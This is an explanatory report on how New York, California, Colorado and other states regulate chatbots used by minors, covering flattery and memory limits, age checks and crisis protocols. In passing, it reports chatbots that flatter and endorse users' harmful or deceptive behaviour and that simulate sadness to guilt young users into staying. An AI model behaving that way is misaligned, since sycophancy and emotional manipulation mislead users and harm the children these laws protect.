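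Injured users could have sued the company that ran the chatbot or the company that developed it, and asked for punitive damages. If a user harmed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the court would have presumed that the chatbot caused or contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. This would have helped families a great deal, because under older law they have to prove causation.

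An amended draft with the same title, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), removed the pronoun ban, the private suits and the presumption. But it broadened the flattery rule, which had applied only when the chatbot put flattery ahead of the user's safety. The amended draft dropped that condition, and so did the signed version.

Gonzalez's last round of amendments removed developers from the law's definition of responsible parties, added the exemption for research and technical tools, and deleted a clause on chatbots that promote physical harm to others. The deletion is odd in a child safety law, because Article 48 forbids a chatbot from encouraging a boy to cut himself but does not clearly forbid it from encouraging him to hit a classmate.

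Press reports made New York's ban sound narrower than it is. *As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action* (Gioino, 2026) described a ban on flattery "built to keep kids engaged", but the statute doesn't limit the ban to flattery with that purpose. Connecticut's law does require an intent to prolong the interaction, so an operator that relied on the press account could comply with Connecticut's law and still violate New York's.

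Reports also disagree about when the law starts. The signed text gives 1 January 2027, as do ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*. Bot Mutiny's blog post *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gave 1 June 2027, and notes that the governor's announcement said only "the coming months". The Senate's page for the bill lists an approval memo, a document in which New York governors sometimes record changes they have agreed with legislators. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) explains that such changes, known as chapter amendments, can alter a law's wording after the legislature has adjourned. A June start might come from such an agreement,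 but an operator that waits for June is taking a considerable risk because the statute gives 1 January.

### What California wants before a chatbot is released

SB 1119 is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Senator Steve Padilla wrote it with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks, who had a parallel bill, AB 2023. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its July analysis of SB 1119 that both bills built on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and then halted. SB 1119 passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

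The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. An operator can avoid most of the new duties by excluding children, though it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. An operator that admits children, or that treats everyone as a child instead of checking ages, has many more duties.

The operator must write a risk assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must cover foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and cite the research and public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify running no tests of its own. It must then take and document steps that reasonably reduce the risks it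 found.

The definition of "substantial modification" matters a lot to a company that updates its model every few weeks. The law defines it as an update that "materially changes" what the chatbot does or how well it does it. A new voice probably doesn't count, but a change in training that makes the chatbot warmer probably should, since warmth can affect how attached a child becomes. The operator is the first to decide whether an update counts.

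The operator must also publish a child safety policy that describes in general terms how the chatbot prevents harm, how it responds when it detects harm, and how the operator handles users' ages, advertising, default settings and crises. Parents will be able to read the policy, but not necessarily the risk assessment behind it.

An existing operator has until 1 January 2029 to complete its first independent audit. It then needs another every two years, plus one before any substantial modification that the risk assessment shows will increase the danger to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so many smaller companion apps won't need an audit before then. The auditor checks whether the operator has adopted policies to comply with the law and followed them. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while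 the public gets only a high-level summary. SB 1119 contains two alternative audit sections, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which applies. Both sections have the same timetable, but one also sets rules for auditors' independence.

GovBuddy's summary above the statute is outdated. It describes yearly risk assessments and an annual public report by the attorney general, neither of which became law.

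### California's limits on memory, time and conversation

From 1 July 2027, a child's account must start with four settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. Persistent memory and push notifications are off. The chatbot also enforces two time limits, rather than just reminding the child to stop: one hour for a single continuous session, and two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots. A 17-year-old whose parents haven't linked an account is therefore limited to two hours a day until she turns 18.

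The law does not set a minimum break between sessions. An operator could presumably let a child close the app after an hour and reopen it a minute later, until she has used up her two hours.

The rule on memory has more exceptions. The chatbot may keep information it needs to protect the child's safety, identify her or apply her preferences. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may store old conversations that the teenager can choose to continue, as long as it does not use them to build a lasting profile. The text also appears to allow memory by default for this age group if the operator has effective controls to keep safeguards from gradually weakening over long use. Earlier drafts were simpler, and the June version would have put every child's account in an "ephemeral mode" that deleted conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory.

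Under the statute, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must notify a linked parent (provided this does not risk serious harm to the child), give the child a quick way to connect directly with a crisis line such as 988, or do both. An operator that offers the crisis line therefore does not have to tell the parent. The legislators misdescribe this rule in their press release, where they promise that a parent will be notified when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm.

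A separate section requires the operator to give notice, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed herself. The operator must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The same duty to keep conversations applies if the operator alerts a parent to an imminent threat, but not if it connects the child to a crisis line. This gives operators a small reason to prefer the crisis line, which the drafters probably did not intend.

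The stricter June draft would have required notice to a linked parent within 12 hours by default whenever an account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final version better accommodates children who are afraid of their parents, but it leaves some parents uninformed.

Operators must take "reasonable measures" to prevent fourteen kinds of reply. Several of these bans resemble other states' rules: the chatbot may not encourage self-harm, disordered eating or violence, take part in obscene exchanges, discourage breaks, or tell children to hide their chatbot use. It also may not claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. It may not express romantic interest, claim to understand the child because of a special relationship, or encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support. Its praise must not be "disproportionate to the context". The list also covers medical diagnosis, sexual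 depictions of real people, targeted advertising, pleas for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going, and discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult.

This list changed a good deal over the summer. The June draft targeted "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined by their effect on the user's autonomy. The final text has the simpler rule on praise instead. The committee's summary of the June draft mentions no rule against romance, so the legislature seems to have added one in August. Other late changes favoured the companies. Summaries of the successive versions, preserved by CalMatters (2026), show that the bill briefly contained a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. The final amendments removed that duty and the right to seek punitive damages. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates those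 amendments to 28 August, three days before the last votes.

Families kept a narrower right to sue. A child who suffers actual harm because an operator broke the rules on crises, defaults, notices or replies can recover damages, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

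California appears to have no chatbot-specific rule on sexual content for minors for the first six months of 2027. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminders and the measures against sexually explicit images. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) notes that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its new obligations begin on 1 July. Nothing in the text delays the deletion. General law still applies, and a sensible operator will leave its safeguards on, but a family whose child is harmed during those six months may be unable to rely on the deleted duties.

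### One poem under two laws

The table applies both laws to one example to show how differently they work once their rules on replies and memory take effect. A 14-year-old shows a general assistant a poem she has written, mentions that school is going badly, and returns the next day. The operator knows her age, and her parents have not changed any settings. For California, "forbidden" means that the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the reply, except in the case of memory, which it must switch off.

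| The chatbot's reply | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| "The repeated line slows the second verse down." | Permitted | Permitted |
| "I think the second verse is weaker than the first." | Forbidden as a personal opinion, read literally | Permitted |
| "I love the ending." | Forbidden as an opinion, and possibly as a claim to emotion | Unclear: the praise is mild, but "love" may imply emotion |
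| "You're the most gifted poet of your generation." | Forbidden as flattery | Forbidden as disproportionate praise |
| "As your writing coach, I'd cut the last line." | Forbidden as a professional role | Permitted |
| "What happened at school?" | Probably permitted | Permitted |
| "Do you feel lonely there?" | Unclear: it may go beyond a direct response | Permitted |
| "Your teachers don't understand you the way I do." | Forbidden as a personal relationship | Forbidden as a claim to a special relationship |
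| "You could talk to your mum or a school counsellor." | Permitted | Permitted |
| Next day: "Did school go any better today?" | Forbidden | Forbidden unless a parent turns memory on |
| Next day, she pastes the poem in again and asks for a title | Permitted | Permitted |
| Next day, she reopens the old conversation and continues it | Unclear: the poem may be a personal matter | Unclear: the exception for stored conversations covers only ages 16 and 17 |

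New York's rule on opinions has some of the same effect as the abandoned pronoun ban. On a literal reading, the chatbot can criticise the second verse in an observation about the poem, but it breaks the law if it begins the same criticism with "I think". A company could train a model to phrase criticism as observation, and some teachers might prefer that. But the rule also covers honest criticism, which is the usual remedy for flattery, so a cautious operator might have its model avoid judging children's writing at all.

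The coach better illustrates how the laws differ in aim. California's law forbids a chatbot to claim a special bond or encourage emotional reliance, and a writing coach doesn't need to do either. New York's law forbids the role itself. The clause covers any professional relationship, though its sponsors may have been thinking of chatbots that pose as therapists, so a product that introduces itself as "your maths tutor" would have to change its introduction.

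A good reply matters most to her remark about school, which is also where New York's law is hardest to apply. She raised the subject, so asking what happened seems a direct response, but asking whether she is lonely introduces an emotion she has not mentioned. A careful adult might well ask that, because a child who says that school is going badly often means something more specific. An operator that wanted to avoid penalties would tell its model not to ask. The chatbot would then wait for a child to name her own distress, which some children can't do.

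The memory rules could matter more if she had also written on the first day that she had been cutting herself. California lets the chatbot retain information needed for her safety, so on the second day it could respond more carefully to a poem about blood. New York's clause expressly covers information about mental health and has no safety exception. An operator could argue that Article 48 leaves Article 47 in place, including the duty to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal talk, and that detection sometimes requires looking back at earlier messages. That seems the better reading, but the legislature could have made it explicit.

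The same memory clause also protects her, because a chatbot that began the second day by asking about school would give her a reason to come back on the third. Both legislatures treated this continuity as a source of attachment and accepted losing some useful help to limit it, though California left the final decision to parents.

### Objections to the wording

The Business Council of New York State, a lobby group for employers, said in a memo of 9 May that the New York bill defined chatbots too broadly and would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the council also argued that the bill imposed strict liability on conduct that deceived nobody, and that the state should give Article 47 time to work first.

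The council's complaint about private suits with punitive damages no longer applies, because the signed law does not allow such suits. The prediction of a ban is also too strong, because a chatbot that explains photosynthesis without opinions, compliments or memory remains lawful. But the complaint about strict liability still applies after every amendment. If one stray compliment can count as a violation, the safest course for a company with few young users is to exclude them. The same problem led Newsom to veto AB 1064.

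Criticism of the laws' vagueness has also come from outside the industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories were broadly worded or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". That seems a fair question about the clauses on opinions and emotions, but much less so about those on suicide, secrecy or sex.

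Supporters of New York's law have mostly answered critics by describing the harm. Gonzalez argued that innovation must not "come at the expense of children's safety" (Hoodline, 2026). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt keeps them talking. That is a good reason to ban emotional appeals, but a weaker reason to ban a chatbot from giving the opinion that a verse is too long. The attorney general can address the law's vagueness by writing rules, which could define flattery or excuse isolated mistakes. Such rules would help companies most if they were issued before January.

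California business groups objected more to how burdensome SB 1119 would be than to how much it would cover. A coalition led by the state's chamber of commerce called the bill overly prescriptive and opposed it unless amended, and the American Innovators Network said it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) also objected that the bill overlapped with SB 243, which it said "only goes into effect starting July 1, 2027", though only SB 243's reporting duty starts on that date.

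The final act addresses some of these complaints. It replaces SB 243's duties to minors instead of adding to them, lets one risk assessment cover a group of similar chatbots, and delays smaller companies' first audit until 2032. Wicks said that the bill's authors had "negotiated for months with stakeholders" and kept the essential safeguards. Some child safety groups, including Children Now and Encode, had supported the bill but wanted it to be stronger.

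The evidence for a rule on flattery fits New York's wording better than California's. The Assembly committee cited a study by Stanford computer scientists that found AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Even one such conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, yet users trusted the flattering systems more. A company that wants people to return therefore has little commercial reason to fix the problem. The harm in that study came from agreement rather than compliments. If a boy says that he lied to a friend and the chatbot replies that anyone would have done the same, it has hardly praised him. New York's ban on sycophancy plainly covers that reply, but California's rule on "excessive praise or flattery" may not.

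## How do companies now decide who is a child?

The limits on flattery, romance and memory apply only to minors, but an operator cannot see who is typing. For years, most online services asked new users for a date of birth and accepted the answer. In February 2026, AVPA (2026), a trade association of companies that sell age checks, reported that no state required age verification up front for general access to AI. Colorado, California and New York have since passed chatbot laws that will require operators to do more than ask users their age from 1 January 2027.

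### From actual knowledge to a duty to find out

Under SB 243's test of actual knowledge, which applies in California until the end of December, operators have a reason not to estimate users' ages. Suppose a 15-year-old signs up for a chatbot with a false birth year. If the operator's age-estimation system rates her as probably 15, her lawyers can argue that the operator knew she was a minor. A competitor without such a system has a better defence. The statute doesn't specify how confident an estimate must be before it counts as knowledge, so lawyers might tell even a well-meaning company that it is safer not to estimate ages.

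In Oregon and Connecticut, the rules for minors will apply when an operator has reason to believe that a user is under 18. The operator can't ignore evidence it already holds, such as a user's nightly homework questions, but it has no duty to gather more. An operator that deletes conversations quickly has less evidence it must take into account.

Georgia's wording is slightly stronger. Under *Senate Bill 540*, most protections for minors, including hourly notices that the chatbot is AI, apply if the operator "knows or reasonably should have known" the user's age. Lawyers often take "should have known" to include whatever a reasonable inquiry would have turned up. But Georgia has no general duty to estimate ages, although summaries sometimes group it with Colorado. It requires an age check only before an operator opens a feature that may generate sexually explicit content. The act takes effect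 on 1 July 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) describes an act that gives operators a general duty to estimate the ages of account holders and other users by "commercially reasonable" or generally accepted methods. The protections for minors still apply only once the operator knows that a user is a minor. An operator could therefore prefer a crude method, because one that returned "unclear" for half of all teenagers would leave it with very little knowledge of which users are minors.

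California's SB 1119 gives operators a reason to determine users' ages. An operator that instead treats everyone as a child may change the default settings only for people it actually knows to be adults. A 40-year-old nurse whose age the operator had not established would be limited to two hours of chatbot use a day, with no persistent memory. A maker of reading companions for children might accept those limits, but a company selling a general assistant to office workers surely wouldn't.

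In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, the age section lacks the clause that delays most of the act until July. The choice therefore applies from January, but the protections that an operator would extend to everyone do not take effect until July, so an operator that treats everyone as a child appears to have nothing to apply for six months. Under the same text, only public prosecutors, not an injured child, can sue over a failure to determine age.

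The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) allows an operator to offer "unsafe" features only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an approved age check to establish this. The act defines a covered minor as a user the operator actually knows to be a minor. The Business Council of New York State objected that the age checks in an earlier draft contradicted that draft's test of actual knowledge.

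The definition is untidy, but the second condition mostly fixes it. An operator that knows nothing about the 15-year-old meets the first condition but not the second. The law firm Fox Rothschild also concludes that the law pushes operators towards actively checking users' ages. An operator may still serve people without checking their ages, as long as it gives them the version without opinions, flattery or memory.

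### The signal from the phone

California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) is meant to address false birthdays by having the device, rather than the app, ask for the user's age. As Eichen and Leong explain, the operating system must collect a user's age when somebody sets up an account on the device. When the user downloads and launches an app, the app's developer must request an age signal. The operating system or app store replies with one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law then treats the developer as having actual knowledge that the user is in that bracket.

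This could easily settle most cases for a chatbot app. If the girl's mother set up the phone and entered her real age, the app receives "13 to 15" even if the girl types a different age into the app's own form. The operator doesn't need her name or birthday, and it can no longer claim that it didn't know she was a child.

The signal depends on the age entered at setup, so it can be wrong. If a girl is given her father's old tablet, still logged in to his account, it sends an adult's signal. If she opens the chatbot in a web browser instead of the app, Eichen and Leong expect that the signal will often be missing. In that case, SB 1119 applies a second standard from SB 976, a 2024 social media law, which requires the operator to have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor.

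Colorado enacted a similar device law in 2026, according to Recording Law's *Colorado Signs Device-Level Age-Check Law (SB26-051)* (2026). The state's draft chatbot rules would require operators to use the age signals that devices send, and would forbid them to "willfully disregard" reliable evidence that a signal is wrong. If a girl using her father's tablet kept describing her ninth-grade science project, the operator could not rely on the tablet's signal that she was an adult.

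### What three attorneys general are asking for

Much of the detail is in regulations. New York's are final, California's are still a proposal, and Colorado's best-known text is a draft from August.

| | New York | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Final on 28 July 2026; in force 25 January 2027 | Proposed 15 May 2026; under review in late November | Draft of 11 August 2026, meant to start 1 January 2027 |
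| Written for | Social media; the chatbot law borrows the rules | Social media; SB 1119 borrows the standard when the age signal fails | Chatbots |
| User's own claim to be an adult | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough alone |
| Government identity document | Operator must generally offer an alternative | Permitted | Cannot be the only method |
| Accuracy | Maximum error rates by age, certified yearly | Testable, with a measured accuracy rate | Tested, and in line with industry rates |
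| Inconclusive result | User presumed adult if every method fails and the operator knows nothing to the contrary | Operator must take steps to avoid it | Cannot justify treating the user as an adult |

New York's rules implement the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law on social media feeds. ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes three kinds of method for determining a user's age. Age estimation analyses a physical or behavioural trait, for example in a selfie or voice recording. Age inference deduces age from other verified information, such as activity on the platform or the history of an email address. Age verification checks an identity document or official record. An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year.

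New York's rules cap how often a method may pass a minor as an adult, and the caps rise with age. Biometric Update's *New York puts accuracy minimums for age assurance into effect* gives them as 0.1% for children up to 7, 1% for ages 8 to 13, 2% for 14 and 15, 8% for 16 and 15% for 17. The higher caps for older teenagers are sensible, since a face or a writing style hardly changes on an eighteenth birthday, but they allow a method to miss roughly one 17-year-old in seven.

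A method must also detect 98% of attempts to get around it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*, a commentary on the rules, objects that such a percentage means little without a fixed list of tricks to test. A system could detect 98% of attempts that use printed photographs but fail when a child has an older brother complete the check.

New York's chatbot law takes effect 24 days before the final SAFE for Kids Act rules, and it sets simpler conditions to cover the gap. An operator may believe a user who claims to be a minor but not one who claims to be an adult. It must also offer more than one method of checking age, including one that needs no government document or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. The requirement for several methods appears only among these stopgap conditions, although LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety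 bill* reports it as if it were permanent. The statute is unclear about whether the conditions end on 25 January or continue until the attorney general writes rules specifically for chatbots. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that the final rules keep an option without identity documents, both for the first check and for an appeal.

California has little time to finish its rules on determining age. SB 976 requires the attorney general to adopt regulations by 1 January 2027, but in late November the California Department of Justice's official project page, *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), still listed the department as reviewing public comments. A separate state office then has 30 working days to examine the regulations. If it takes all 30, chatbot operators will spend the first weeks of January required to determine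 age "reasonably" without an official explanation of what that means.

The rules proposed in the California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) would require an operator to offer an appeal, guard against fraud and apply its finding across its products, so that a user identified as a minor in the app is also treated as a minor on the website. The department estimates that age assurance would cost operators with the largest user bases an average of $82,707 in the first year. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google, but the department accepts that smaller operators may face relatively higher costs at first.

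Colorado's draft is the only one of the three written with conversations in mind. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would have operators revise an age estimate as new evidence arrives, including what users write. To judge whether an operator wilfully ignored clear evidence that a user is a minor, the department would consider direct statements of age, recurring talk of grade levels and high school, and whether the user consistently plays the child in stories about parents and children. The department would also count it against an operator if its sign-up form automatically filled in a birth date that made the user over 18.

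These provisions answer the worry about crude methods. An operator whose estimate came back "unclear" could not treat that as proof of adulthood and would still have to respond to the homework. The final wording may differ. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft by 23 September and kept comments open until at least 26 October.

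### What the companies use

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a model that predicts users' ages. The company said the model uses the age a person gave, how long their account has existed, when they are usually active and how they use ChatGPT over time. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the teen version. An adult wrongly given the teen version can appeal by submitting a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an identity-checking company.

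On 18 August OpenAI began calling its teen version ChatGPT for Teens. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 gets it automatically, as does anyone whom the system predicts to be under 18. The rollout was worldwide, so the girl with the false birth year might be put in teen mode in Texas as well as in California. That depends on how much information the model has about her. A new account has almost no history, but if OpenAI treated every new account as uncertain, every new adult user would start in teen mode.

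Character.AI uses age to decide who can have open-ended chats. In October 2025 it announced that it would end these chats for under-18s by 25 November, and that it would identify minors using its own model and outside tools, including Persona. An adult whom Character.AI mistakes for a minor loses the app's main feature, whereas an adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can still talk to the chatbot.

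Meta and Google know a lot about many of their users before a chatbot conversation starts. In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. The suspension covered accounts with a teenager's birth date and people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers, based on its prediction technology. Later that year Meta settled with several states, and according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the settlement sets detailed requirements for its age checks. In 2025, Google began estimating the ages of some U.S. account holders from information such as their searches and the kinds of YouTube videos they watched. People could correct a wrong estimate with an identity document or selfie. Google has also offered its Gemini chatbot to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage.

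Anthropic's policy has been to exclude minors, and in December 2025 it said that users of its chatbot, Claude, had to confirm that they were 18 or over. Its software flagged conversations in which users said they were younger, and staff could then close the account. The company was also working on detecting subtler signs of youth. From January a confirmation box will not satisfy SB 1119, even for an operator that excludes children. xAI relied more heavily on its terms of service, which give it no information about who is typing. In 2025 those terms set a minimum age of 13 for its Grok chatbot and required a parent's permission for users under 18.

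### Mistakes in both directions

No published figure shows how well OpenAI's system works. The Next Web reported in August that the company had not disclosed how accurate the system was in testing, how many under-18s it catches or how many of them get back out of teen mode. The other five companies do not appear to have published error rates for their chatbots' age checks either.

The share of minors a system catches and the share of adults it wrongly flags both matter, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The system misses 10,000 minors. It puts 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults in teen mode, so a third of the users in teen mode are adults.

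The share of teen-mode users who are adults is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*], where *p* is the share of all users who are minors, *c* is the share of minors correctly flagged, and *f* is the share of adults wrongly flagged. The table changes one part of the example at a time, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| | Starting example | More sensitive system | Fewer minors |
|---|---|---|---|
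| Minors among 1,000,000 users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Minors caught | 90,000 (90%) | 98,000 (98%) | 18,000 (90%) |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 (5%) | 135,000 (15%) | 49,000 (5%) |
| Adult share of teen mode | 33% | 58% | 73% |

The more sensitive system catches 8,000 more minors but also puts 90,000 more adults in teen mode, or about eleven adults for each additional child. A company that defaults to teen mode when unsure is choosing to catch more minors and misclassify more adults. The last column shows a product that few children use. With the same error rates as the starting example, nearly three-quarters of the people in its teen mode would be adults.

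If the starting system missed 10% of minors at every age, it would meet New York's cap for 17-year-olds but exceed the caps for all younger ages. If the 100,000 minors were spread evenly from 13 to 17, a method that missed exactly as many as New York allows at each age would miss 5,600, including 4,600 aged 16 or 17.

New York doesn't limit how many adults may be wrongly flagged as minors, though testers must measure the rate and operators must offer an appeal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues that the lack of a limit encourages companies to choose methods that turn away too many adults. The criticism is fair, particularly for a service that shuts out anyone it takes for a minor. Still, one reason to tolerate more of these errors is that an adult in teen mode usually notices and can appeal, whereas a 14-year-old in the adult version has no reason to complain.

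The institute also points out that certifying each method separately doesn't establish how well the whole system works. Suppose 20,000 of the 90,000 minors caught in the starting example appeal with a selfie, and the selfie check wrongly passes 8% of them. Then 1,600 minors return to the adult version, and the total missed rises from 10,000 to 11,600. OpenAI combines prediction and selfie checks in this way.

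The public may not learn for some time how accurately companies tell children from adults. New York doesn't require companies to publish their certification reports. California's proposed rules would require social media operators to publish figures on how well they identify minors, but not on how many adults they mistake for minors. SB 1119 applies the same standard for determining age to chatbot operators, but requires them to publish only a "high-level" description of their methods. Meta and Google might therefore have to publish a detection rate for their social platforms but not for their chatbots.

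### Privacy and anonymity

The oldest objection to age checks is about the data they collect. When CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540, it warned that holding identity documents and biometric data makes an organization a prime target for hackers, and that government officials might obtain the data too. The hacking risk is real, and it applies to outside companies that check ages as well as to operators. But the letter overstates what Georgia's law requires. The law requires age checks only for sexually explicit features, and an operator may use age estimation and turn to identity documents only "where necessary".

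Legislators have mostly responded by requiring operators to delete age-check data. New York requires deletion immediately after an attempt to check someone's age, unless another law requires operators to keep the data, and bars any other use. Colorado's draft would require deletion after the minimum time needed for compliance. Georgia's limit is much weaker than it first appears, because operators may keep the data for 24 hours or another period permitted by law, "whichever is longer". Deletion also doesn't help people who are afraid to hand over a passport or don't have one.

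It is harder to protect anonymity by deleting data. A teenager who wants to ask about abuse at home, or an adult with an embarrassing medical question, may stay silent if they must first show their face. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could help. A trusted body must still check the person's age once and issue a digital credential, but the person's phone can then use that credential to prove to the chatbot's operator that she is over 18 without revealing her name or birthday. Colorado's draft lists the technique as an accepted method, and California's proposal also permits it.

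In its comments on New York's social media rules, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) suggested instead that platforms turn restricted features off for everyone and check age only when a user asks to turn them on. New York's chatbot law allows roughly this arrangement. An anonymous user could ask a plain chatbot about abuse or illness without an age check, and would have to prove her age only if she wanted it to remember her or give opinions. This doesn't work if a company excludes minors altogether, because everyone must then pass the check before asking anything.

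Privacy groups disagree about the rules. EPIC (2026) welcomed California's proposal, saying it would protect both privacy and speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes age gates of this kind. In *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, Alajaji (2026) warned the group's readers in November that ordinary browsing in both states would look noticeably different starting in January. TikTok, Meta and Google have challenged SB 976 in court.

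Age prediction estimates age from behaviour, so most users don't have to show a document. In the starting example, only the 45,000 wrongly flagged adults would have reason to show a face or identity document, compared with all 1,000,000 users if the operator verified everyone. However, software would examine how all 1,000,000 use the product. One rule in Colorado's draft would require operators to collect only the data they need to establish age, and also to keep reassessing age from conversations, behaviour and payment methods. An operator could meet both requirements by scanning messages for signs of age and storing only the resulting estimate, but the software would still have read the messages.

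## How have disclosures, break reminders and crisis messages changed?

Before the first companion chatbot laws took effect, some companies began telling users that their chatbots were not real or prompting them to take breaks.

### Labels and break reminders

In December 2024, Character.AI was adding reminders that its chatbots are not real, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). It also had a wellness reminder that appeared after an hour-long session, and it planned to stop teenagers from dismissing it. When California signed its three-hour rule ten months later, Character.AI was about to end open-ended chats for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would limit them to two hours of chat a day, and then to less, in the weeks before the change. Users the company recognises as minors now have few chats in which a break reminder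 could appear, though teenagers can still make videos and stories with the characters, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

OpenAI began showing break reminders to ChatGPT users of all ages on 4 August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). That was three weeks before the Raines sued and ten weeks before Newsom signed SB 243. Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long* describes the company's sample pop-up, which was headed "Just checking in" and asked whether this was a good time for a break. The user had to press a "Keep chatting" button to continue.

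The sample would have met only half of California's rule, which also requires the reminder to tell a known minor that the chatbot is not human. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published on 16 July, said that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT would get more frequent reminders. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) added the other half with a promise of "product cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI". The help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, says only that reminders "may encourage breaks". None of these pages gives an interval, so parents cannot tell from them whether a teenager would see a reminder during a three-hour session.

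Google has concentrated on how its chatbot describes itself. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes protections meant to keep Gemini from claiming to be human when it talks to minors. Google also asks parents of children under 13 to explain that Gemini is "an AI tool, not a person to confide in". Meta announced new protections for teenagers in July 2026, but they did not include a timed reminder.

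| Product | What the company has announced for minors | Interval | Compared with California's three-hour reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Reminders that characters are not real (December 2024); no open-ended chat (November 2025) | One hour, before the chats ended | Exceeded it, then largely removed the need for it |
| ChatGPT | Break reminders (August 2025), more often for teenagers (July 2026); cues that it is AI (August 2026) | Not published | Covers both required messages; timing unknown |
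| Gemini | Protections against claiming to be human (described April 2026) | None announced | No visible change |
| Meta AI | Crisis referrals and parent alerts (July 2026) | None announced | No visible change |

A company can show a pop-up without announcing it, so the last two rows are not evidence that Google or Meta is breaking the law. Washington's requirement of hourly notices for minors, which starts on 1 January, will be harder for ChatGPT to meet, because a reminder that satisfies California could come two hours late.

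Some smaller apps admit only adults, so California's duties towards known minors rarely apply to them. One is Pi, a chatbot from Inflection AI. The company's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which cites California's companion chatbot law, says Pi tells users it is AI in their first chat and whenever they ask. If New York's 2025 companion law covers Pi, these disclosures aren't enough, because the law requires repeated notices to adults as well.

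### How a crisis protocol works

Suppose that a 15-year-old has linked her account to her mother's, and one night she types that everyone would be better off without her.

Software has to detect signs of risk before it can respond to them. CHAI's *Safety Center*, the safety page of a companion app for adults, says that the app scans every user message for self-harm content as it arrives. Anthropic's published protocol for Claude describes a wider search, which also picks up people asking how to help a friend in distress and stories that centre on suicide. The girl's message is hard to detect because it doesn't mention death. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) explains that clinicians treat the feeling of being a burden as an implicit sign of risk. It adds that the strongest predictors are past suicide attempts and self-harm, and that most AI systems have no access to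 that history.

Companies disagree about how much the chatbot should then say. CHAI's system either refuses to generate a response or substitutes a safer one. Pi acknowledges the user's distress and urges them to seek support, but may pause the conversation. Anthropic trains Claude to remain supportive while encouraging the user to contact other people.

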